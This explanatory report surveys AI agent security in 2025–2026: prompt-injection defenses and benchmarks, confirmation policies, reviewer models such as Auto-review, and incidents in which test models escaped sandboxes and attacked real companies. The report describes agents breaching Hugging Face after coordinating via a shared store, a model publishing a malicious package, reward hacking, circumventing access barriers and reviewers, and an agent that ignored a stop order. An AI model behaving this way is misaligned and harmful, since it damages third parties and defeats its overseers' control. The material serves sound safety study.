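CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses only the user's request to decide which steps a task needs and where data may flow between them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses agents of this type, in which a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside content, and a monitor outside the model then allows or denies each tool call. For the venue task, the plan might be to read the listings, extract each hall's price and capacity, choose the cheapest suitable one and email the guests. No step sends the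 guest list to a venue, so the monitor would block that call even if a listing misled the reading model.

Another design, Fides, labels data by how secret it is and how far the agent can trust it. If a label stays attached to the guest list through every step, the software can refuse to send the list to an unapproved address, whatever explanation the model generates.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested such a separation in OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent, using 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. The new design split the work between agents with different tools and made them communicate in a fixed data format. The format alone reduced the success rate to 14.18%, separating the agents alone reduced it to 0.31%, or 2 attacks, and the two together stopped all 649 attacks. However, the attacks were written for a different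 target, and someone who knew about the separation would aim at the messages between the agents.

*Twin Agent* (2026) reports that successful injections against the strongest models seem to need fairly long text. Its design therefore passes only a short, compressed message to the privileged agent, which may leave too little room for an injection.

Separation prevents the attacker from adding steps, but the data can still be false, as when a venue lies about its price. If the plan includes writing to the address on the venue's page, an attacker who controls the page also controls where that message goes. A fixed plan also fits some tasks poorly. An agent navigating an unfamiliar website often can't know its next click until it has seen the page, and a plan may have to change if a hall is full. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that isolating outside content makes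 it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources. These designs are most promising for repetitive business tasks with predictable steps, and would limit a general assistant more.

### Progress on the benchmarks

In July 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's model without the product's other safeguards. The model ignored 99.5% of the irrelevant instructions and data-theft attempts in synthetic web pages that it read as text. It did worse against red-team attacks through the visual browser, resisting 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. An o3-based version of Operator had resisted 75% of the attacks that required fetching data, so the newer agent did worse on the test closest to the guest-list case.

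By September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or to about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. The rise from 67% in 2025 to 99.79% in 2026 is harder to interpret, because the earlier figure comes from a small family of browser attacks and the later one is an average over automated attacks in many settings. By then, OpenAI had dropped two of its other injection tests because recent models scored too well on them.

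Gray Swan's benchmark allows a rough comparison between companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on different sets of attacks. Both companies' results include GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Gray Swan attack set | GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 attempts | Newer model, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,130 attacks from early 2026, reported by Anthropic | 20.0% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| 1,810 attacks from early 2026 and April 2026, reported by OpenAI | 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

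Opus 5 looks more resistant than Astra, but the ranking is weakly supported because Sol is the only model tested on both sets of attacks. Comparing the scores directly, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra, would be unfair to Astra, because Sol's scores suggest that OpenAI's set was harder. Opus 5 let through a tenth as many attacks as Sol did on the same set, while Astra let through about a third as many as Sol did on OpenAI's set. Opus 5 also ran without additional safeguards, while Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

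Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts at each, and no attack succeeded when auto mode was on. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's outgoing actions and blocks dangerous ones. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model used extended reasoning and 15 when it didn't. Claude Mythos 5 did far worse without safeguards, with 29.7% of attempts succeeding, but it also had no failures in auto mode. Opus 5's perfect score is therefore probably due more to auto mode than to the model's own resistance.

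A model's resistance to these attacks can also vary by setting. VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, with up to 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical desktop with extended reasoning and without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Safeguards reduced the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

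### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attacker can send another email, so the success rate of a single attempt understates the risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Astra, *p* is 0.21%, so 100 attempts would give a 19% chance of at least one success, and 500 would give a 65% chance. For the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which Cross reports resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, about 24 attempts would give a 50% chance.

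Real attempts aren't independent, and the published results show how much this matters.

| Test | Success per attempt | Expected with independent attempts and equally weak scenarios | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, 200 attempts | 0.56% | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, desktop, 200 attempts | 0.54% | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |

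The Opus 5 results are for the model with extended reasoning and no added safeguards. Successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios, and none worked in the others. On the desktop, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario. The average success rate therefore overstates the danger in most scenarios and badly understates it in that one, where about 7.5% of attempts worked and ten attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

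An attacker who targets many people can succeed even if each attack is unlikely to work. If 100,000 agents each met one attack with an average success rate of 0.21%, the expected number of successes would be 210, whether or not the attempts were independent. Product safeguards should lower that number, since OpenAI's figure measures only the model's own resistance.

OpenAI tested dots against repeated attacks. In one test, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks by a version of GPT-Red that knew the dot's task, tools and rules for asking permission. OpenAI ran this test 100 times, and no attack succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email using the dot's responses. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such chains of revisions, and none succeeded.

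If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate may still be above zero, but with 95% confidence it is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*.

The upper limit on the attack success rate depends on what counts as a trial. Counting each of the 16,600 attack emails in the bulk test gives a limit of 0.018% per email. But emails in the same run reach the same dot during the same task, and a dot that has recognised several attacks may be more suspicious of the next one. Counting only the 100 runs gives a limit of 3% per run. This more cautious limit would still allow up to 3 in every 100 users to suffer a successful attack after receiving a similar number of attack emails.

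Counting each refined email as a separate trial gives a limit of about 0.11%. OpenAI gave the dot a fresh context each time, so it couldn't remember earlier attacks and become more wary. But GPT-Red did remember them, and it revised each email from the last, keeping the same scenario and goal. A chain that began with a hopeless approach might therefore produce 26 hopeless emails. The 100 chains are closer to independent trials, and counting those again gives a limit of about 3%.

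Even so, the dots did better than Astra's average would predict. At that average, 0.21% per attempt, OpenAI should have seen about 35 successes among the 16,600 emails and five or six among the refined attempts. The rules telling dots when to ask permission may have helped, or the email attacks may have been easier to resist than those in Astra's main test. Both dots tests also used versions of GPT-Red, and related attackers had supplied attacks for Astra's training, so the 3% limit does not apply to an attacker with a different style.

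### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, and outside experts agreed (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The argument is that as long as models receive commands and outside content in the same context, some wording may lead them to confuse the two, and nobody can test every wording.

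Results from 2026 suggest a less gloomy outlook. The Decoder called the score of zero in 129 browser scenarios a big deal, given OpenAI's admission. In a public challenge, people emailed an OpenClaw agent to try to make it reveal a secret, and none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. This surprised Willison (2026), long a prominent sceptic. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, which attackers had often broken on a graphical desktop, and its instructions explicitly forbade it to reveal secrets or run commands in response to an email. Willison thinks the developers' training has made these attacks much harder.

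However, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a recent benchmark of long business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding problems, but that doesn't invalidate an attack that worked. By the rule of three, even Anthropic's perfect browser score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios.

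Both sides can be right, because an agent can be safe enough for some tasks without a guarantee that it will never obey planted text. Nobody has such a guarantee for a general-purpose agent, and more training is unlikely to provide one. But people also fall for fraudulent emails, and companies manage that risk by limiting what any one employee can do. OpenAI expects that the most intelligent models will eventually resist such manipulation better than people do. A failure rate of 0.21% may already be low enough for an agent that compares venues, where a mistake does little harm, but it would be far too high for an agent that reads hundreds of strangers' emails a week and can empty a bank account.

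Resistance also varies widely between models from the same company. In Anthropic's Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, more than twice the rate for Sol. But a cheaper model isn't always easier to hijack. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in the coding and browser tests, though it did worse on the desktop. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page can succeed without defeating Astra or Opus 5 if agents running on less resistant models visit the same page.

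## Permissions, confirmations and limits on what an agent may do

An agent that has accepted a planted instruction or misread a date does no harm until it acts on the error, so developers put a last set of controls between the model's decision and its effect. Some are rules that the model learns or reads, such as asking the user before paying. Others are software that works whatever the model decides, such as a block on certain websites.

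A rule alone may not stop an agent from acting without permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirmation, and didn't stop when told to.

### Asking first and refusing outright

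For Operator, OpenAI separated the goals a user might have from the steps the agent would take towards them. It graded both by how much harm they could do and how hard that harm would be to undo. Operator could search for shoes freely but had to ask the user before buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky to allow at all.

On 607 test tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. The two numbers are close, so OpenAI may have counted a mistake as prevented whenever Operator asked. But a confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user reads the question and notices the error.

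ChatGPT agent did about as well six months later, asking for confirmation in 91.0% of cases. OpenAI thinks the true rate was higher because many of the recorded failures came from flaws in the test. Among critical actions, the agent asked before sending 99.9% of high-stakes messages and before every payment or change to who could open a document. An agent booking a venue would almost certainly ask before paying the deposit, but it might move a calendar entry without asking. These figures don't show how often the agent asked unnecessarily, which matters if too many questions lead people to stop reading them.

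OpenAI also trained ChatGPT agent to refuse some tasks even if the user wanted them done. It refused 97.0% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89.0% of high-stakes ones such as transfers between accounts. The o3-based Operator had refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks. The lower figure is less worrying because an agent that wrongly started a transfer should still have stopped to ask before completing it. The agent also passed all ten manual tests in which a user wanted a decision about housing, employment or credit based on highly sensitive personal data, but ten tests are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about one in four.

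Two other controls don't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI blocks its agents from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. It also uses Watch Mode, which paused Operator on email sites when the user stopped watching. In ChatGPT agent, Watch Mode turned on when, for example, the visual browser entered a logged-in email or bank account, and it stayed on for the rest of the task.

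Watch Mode can check that the user is present, but not that they are paying attention. It also removes much of the reason to delegate a task, since the user has to sit and watch.

### What a confirmation policy adds to a better model

In newer products, the agent receives the confirmation policy as written instructions along with its task, and OpenAI trains its models to follow them. OpenAI tested the policy's effect in realistic workplace software for messaging, email, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

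| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some rates are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one only on tasks where that outcome was possible.

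The policy prevented more than half of Sol's bad outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. Even without the policy, Astra did better than Sol did with it. The most likely explanation is that training had already taught Astra most of the caution the policy calls for. Written rules may therefore matter most for products that run on older or cheaper models. With the policy, the rate of bad outcomes for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, fell from 19.7% to 7.2%.

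Astra's remaining failures may also be hard to prevent with a rule about asking. A purchase has an obvious stopping point, the button that commits the money, and the policy seemed to help even Astra there. But a data leak can be a side effect of something the user wanted. For example, an agent might send a caterer the event spreadsheet without noticing that a second sheet lists the guests' medical needs. A rule to ask before sharing sensitive data wouldn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't know it is sharing any.

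That explanation is a guess, and the difference between 4.3% and 4.5% is too small to show that the policy made leaks worse. But if the guess is right, technical limits on where data can go will reduce Astra's leaks more than better wording will.

### How often people read what they approve

Confirmations also depend on the user catching what the model missed. Most of the evidence on whether users do this comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than shopping agents do.

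Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

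The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing manual approval. Still, low stakes don't easily explain why people became less careful as the session went on.

Yan studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three designs:

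- People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.
- In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but people approved 46% of them.
- A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40%.

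The third group did worst largely because people didn't commit to their own rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach the agent asked them about. They still felt about as much in control as the others. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

Some approvals were reasonable: most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. But more than a third of those asked in each group also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

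Part of the problem is that some prompts give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval and 31 to uninformative prompts, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

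*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only a single-line command. More informative displays, such as a plan or a before-and-after view of a file, are less common. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that more informative displays might help. Plans also give people more to disagree about, so better presentation may not explain the whole gap.

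Another improvement would be to show whether an action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that reversibility affected which permissions they were willing to give. Some also described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more there than anyone had asked. A prompt that appears only when an agent leaves the workspace would miss these extra actions.

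Too many permission prompts can protect people less than a few would. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away, and only three read them carefully. The sample is tiny, but usage data show the same habit. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". That rule removes most of the protection, because a Python program can do almost anything.

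### Sandboxes and a second model as reviewer

A sandbox lets an agent ask for approval less often by making most actions safe enough to run without it. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs on a user's computer, by default it has no network access and can change files only in the active workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It can work freely within those limits but needs approval to go beyond them.

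With Auto-review, a second model decides whether to give that approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the sandbox stays the same and only the reviewer changes. The reviewer considers the user's request, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure for it to treat approval as another obstacle. If the reviewer refuses, the main agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method.

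Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer approach four times and stopped to ask a person three times. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

In tests with invented cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as deleting something the user wanted to keep. It caught 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks of the main kinds. It approved 99.1% of real requests, but that figure means little by itself, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

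Anthropic measured the trade-off between missing bad actions and blocking good ones in auto mode, its equivalent of Auto-review. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, checks each potentially risky action. A slower check then re-examines the flagged actions.

| Part of auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
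| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent taking 200 harmless actions would trigger 17 false alarms with the filter alone, but usually one or none with both stages. In exchange, Anthropic accepts that about one in six overeager actions gets through. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Better knowledge of dangerous commands won't fix this, because the same command can be acceptable to one user and harmful to another.

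Whether such a reviewer is good enough depends on whom it replaces. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. A careful expert might still do better than auto mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But it has made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, and in October 2026 it announced the same for most Claude apps.

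Results from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

Outside attackers also got past Auto-review more often than OpenAI's own tests suggest. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The injections succeeded 19.03% of the time with no restrictions and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version, and the test left out the safeguards in OpenAI's own browser extension.

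Auto-review also can't stop harm inside the sandbox, because it never examines actions taken there. OpenAI's red-teamers sometimes misled it into approving commands it should have refused, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

### Agents that work for days

A coding agent's sandbox has a fairly clear boundary, the project folder, but a dot works in email, calendars and shared documents, where the boundary depends on what its user meant, possibly several days ago.

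OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority among the agent's instructions than the confirmation policy has in Codex. On a harder version of the workplace tests, dots failed severely in 0.84% of cases, slightly less often than Astra did in Codex. Human testers had earlier found weaknesses in when dots asked for confirmation and how they handled sensitive information. OpenAI revised the policy, which fixed these problems in the scenarios it retested, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

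Permission can also change while a dot is working. In 49 test episodes, OpenAI altered something partway through a task, for example by withdrawing permission or narrowing what the dot was authorised to do. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which the permission explicitly changed. OpenAI notes that the boundaries were somewhat ambiguous in the four failures. The result is good but rests on little data. Passing 17 out of 17 would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were 10%.

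Dots had more trouble when given several jobs in a row. OpenAI gave them an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one, and often changed what they were authorised to do without telling them. They had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job to an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. There were no severe violations. Giving the model an explicit reasoning budget improved the results in the longer runs.

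A longer run has more chances to go wrong, so some increase is inevitable. But if every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The observed rate was higher, which may be chance or may mean that old permissions become easier to confuse as they accumulate. For example, a dot that was allowed to send the guest list to the caterer on Monday might send it to the florist on Thursday.

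Dots also use Auto-review, with instructions adapted to their work. To test it, OpenAI took employees' real sessions and edited them so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the sentence where the user agreed to it. The reviewer generally did well, but slightly worse when the authorisation was ambiguous, the same weakness that Anthropic found in auto mode. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer refused ordinary work. False alarms are more disruptive here than in a supervised session, because a dot that stops to ask a question at midnight may wait until morning for the answer.

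### How Anthropic, Google and Meta set permissions

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser agent. In the first, the user approves Claude's actions, and in the second, an automated check reviews them. The third skips both approvals and automated checks. The second mode is the default in the newer version of the side panel.

Some limits apply in every mode. Claude must ask before entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation, and it may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files. It could find a venue, for example, but not pay the deposit, whereas ChatGPT agent could pay after asking. When approvals are skipped, these prohibitions presumably depend on Claude's training, because nothing else checks its actions. Anthropic also blocks adult and known piracy sites, and Claude asks before opening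 financial sites.

Anthropic's desktop agent is harder to restrict. Ordinary Cowork tasks run in a temporary, isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, but when Claude controls the user's screen, no sandbox separates it from the applications, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Claude asks before using each application, and some sensitive ones, such as trading platforms, are off-limits by default.

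Granting an agent access to a whole application gives the user only coarse control. A connector can let an agent read email but not send it, while an agent that controls the screen can also click "Send". Anthropic warns that these clicks don't go through the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. One application can also open another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Claude tries connectors first, then the browser, and controls the screen only if neither works, which is both safer and faster.

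Google leaves more to the developers who build on its models. The model proposes a click or keystroke, and Google's safety system can mark the action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. The developer's code then carries out the action. According to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, the application can also decide whether to continue after a refusal. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) recorded a clarification in June 2026 that developers who switch off some safety policies may still receive confirmation requests and must handle them. Two products built on the same Google model could therefore protect their users quite differently.

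Meta uses a system called Sentinel to check what its Muse agent does. Gear Live (2026), quoting Meta, reports that Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but separately from it, and that nothing Muse does can reach the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user. For purchases, Muse can use a card number that works only once, so a dishonest shop never gets the real one, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

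Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. This could prevent some of the errors that dots made over long runs, because the permission given on Monday to share the guest list would have expired by Thursday. But the agent may have to ask again each time a permission expires, and Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving them by reflex. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and takes lower-risk ones without asking if the user has already authorised them.

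## Detecting and stopping actions the user never authorised

A permission protects the user only if the agent respects it. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies during security tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those companies. In the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in detail, no outsider had hijacked the models, which went far outside an assigned exercise while trying to finish it.

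### Four Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found a fourth in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers all four. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, the firm that also tested Astra's hacking ability.

The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

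| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document suggested that the target would install a certain software package | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
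| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Entered an outside machine, collected credentials and read one person's information | It used up its token budget |

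In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September, it no longer accepted that explanation for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

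Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model then wrote more often that it might do harm, but it continued about as often as before. It abandoned its route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that it had reached the live internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead in 22% of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

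Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access wasn't permitted cut the share in which the model acted against the company from 69% to 23%. In most of that 23%, it only read data.

Clearer limits and a working way to quit might have prevented much of the harm. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in bounds, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. A rule given at the start of a ten-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four steps of finding its target gone. The early Opus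 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with one another, hid what they did or pursued goals beyond the exercise, but it did find fault with its own training. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that reward the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks it. The version it released was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees had found that version much more usable, but Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

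Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But isolation can't be the only safeguard for agents that people buy to use the web. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

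### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident on 21 July involving its own agents, which were working on tasks from the exploit benchmark ExploitGym. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

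The agents could fetch software from a shared internal store. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they began leaving messages for one another there, and from 8 July they used weaknesses in the store to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production infrastructure using flaws in its systems and login credentials that other people had exposed online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also entered a Modal Labs customer's environment and an account on another, unnamed service.

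OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the store as a message board and a way through the network, but they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed cyber tests two days later, but the agents were on the internet within another day. OpenAI did not connect its models with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

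OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. About 22% of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Training had made the problem worse through reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by a route its developer didn't intend. For example, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating, and probing of the surrounding systems, had increased during training runs that contributed to the incident.

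The day before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had breached Hugging Face, it said that a different pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI paused that model. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed a similar breach in September, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Four developers with different models and training methods had the same kind of failure within months, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's mistake.

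### Tests that tempt a model to break a rule

Developers now test models in situations where the easiest way to finish a task is to ignore a limit. One of OpenAI's tests starts just after the model has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, and the model fails if it looks for a way around it. Another starts after Auto-review, a second model that decides whether to approve risky commands, has refused a request.

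OpenAI also created a test based on the pressure that led to the Hugging Face incident. It chose some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that was outside the task. Breaking into that system is hard, but easier than solving the assigned problem. In another test, a model doing a browsing task finds a message board with notes that encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access.

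| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tries to get around a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Attacks off-limits infrastructure when stuck | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% |

These are large improvements. OpenAI couldn't have trained Astra on the first two tests, because it created them after training had finished. It built the planted-flag test after the Hugging Face incident and didn't design any training tasks to imitate it, although its training penalises cheating in general. When OpenAI reran that test later in September, Sol attacked the off-limits system slightly more often than before, in 59.6% of cases, while Astra still made no attempt.

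Astra's 19% is still high for a model that works in people's accounts, even though the barriers were mostly low-stakes and OpenAI ran the test without the product safeguards that might have stopped the model. An employee who tried to get around nearly one in five access restrictions would soon lose their job. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol improved only modestly on its predecessor in this test, and it followed the message board's improper instructions in 11% of cases.

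Astra also did worse in a simulation by AISI. The institute gave it difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust and submitting malicious code. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. So the zero in OpenAI's test doesn't extend to similar situations with different temptations. The result supports the lesson from the Claude incidents that a clearly stated boundary prevents most violations but not all.

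To estimate how often Astra would overstep in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had the model redo the last turn of each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged turns, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

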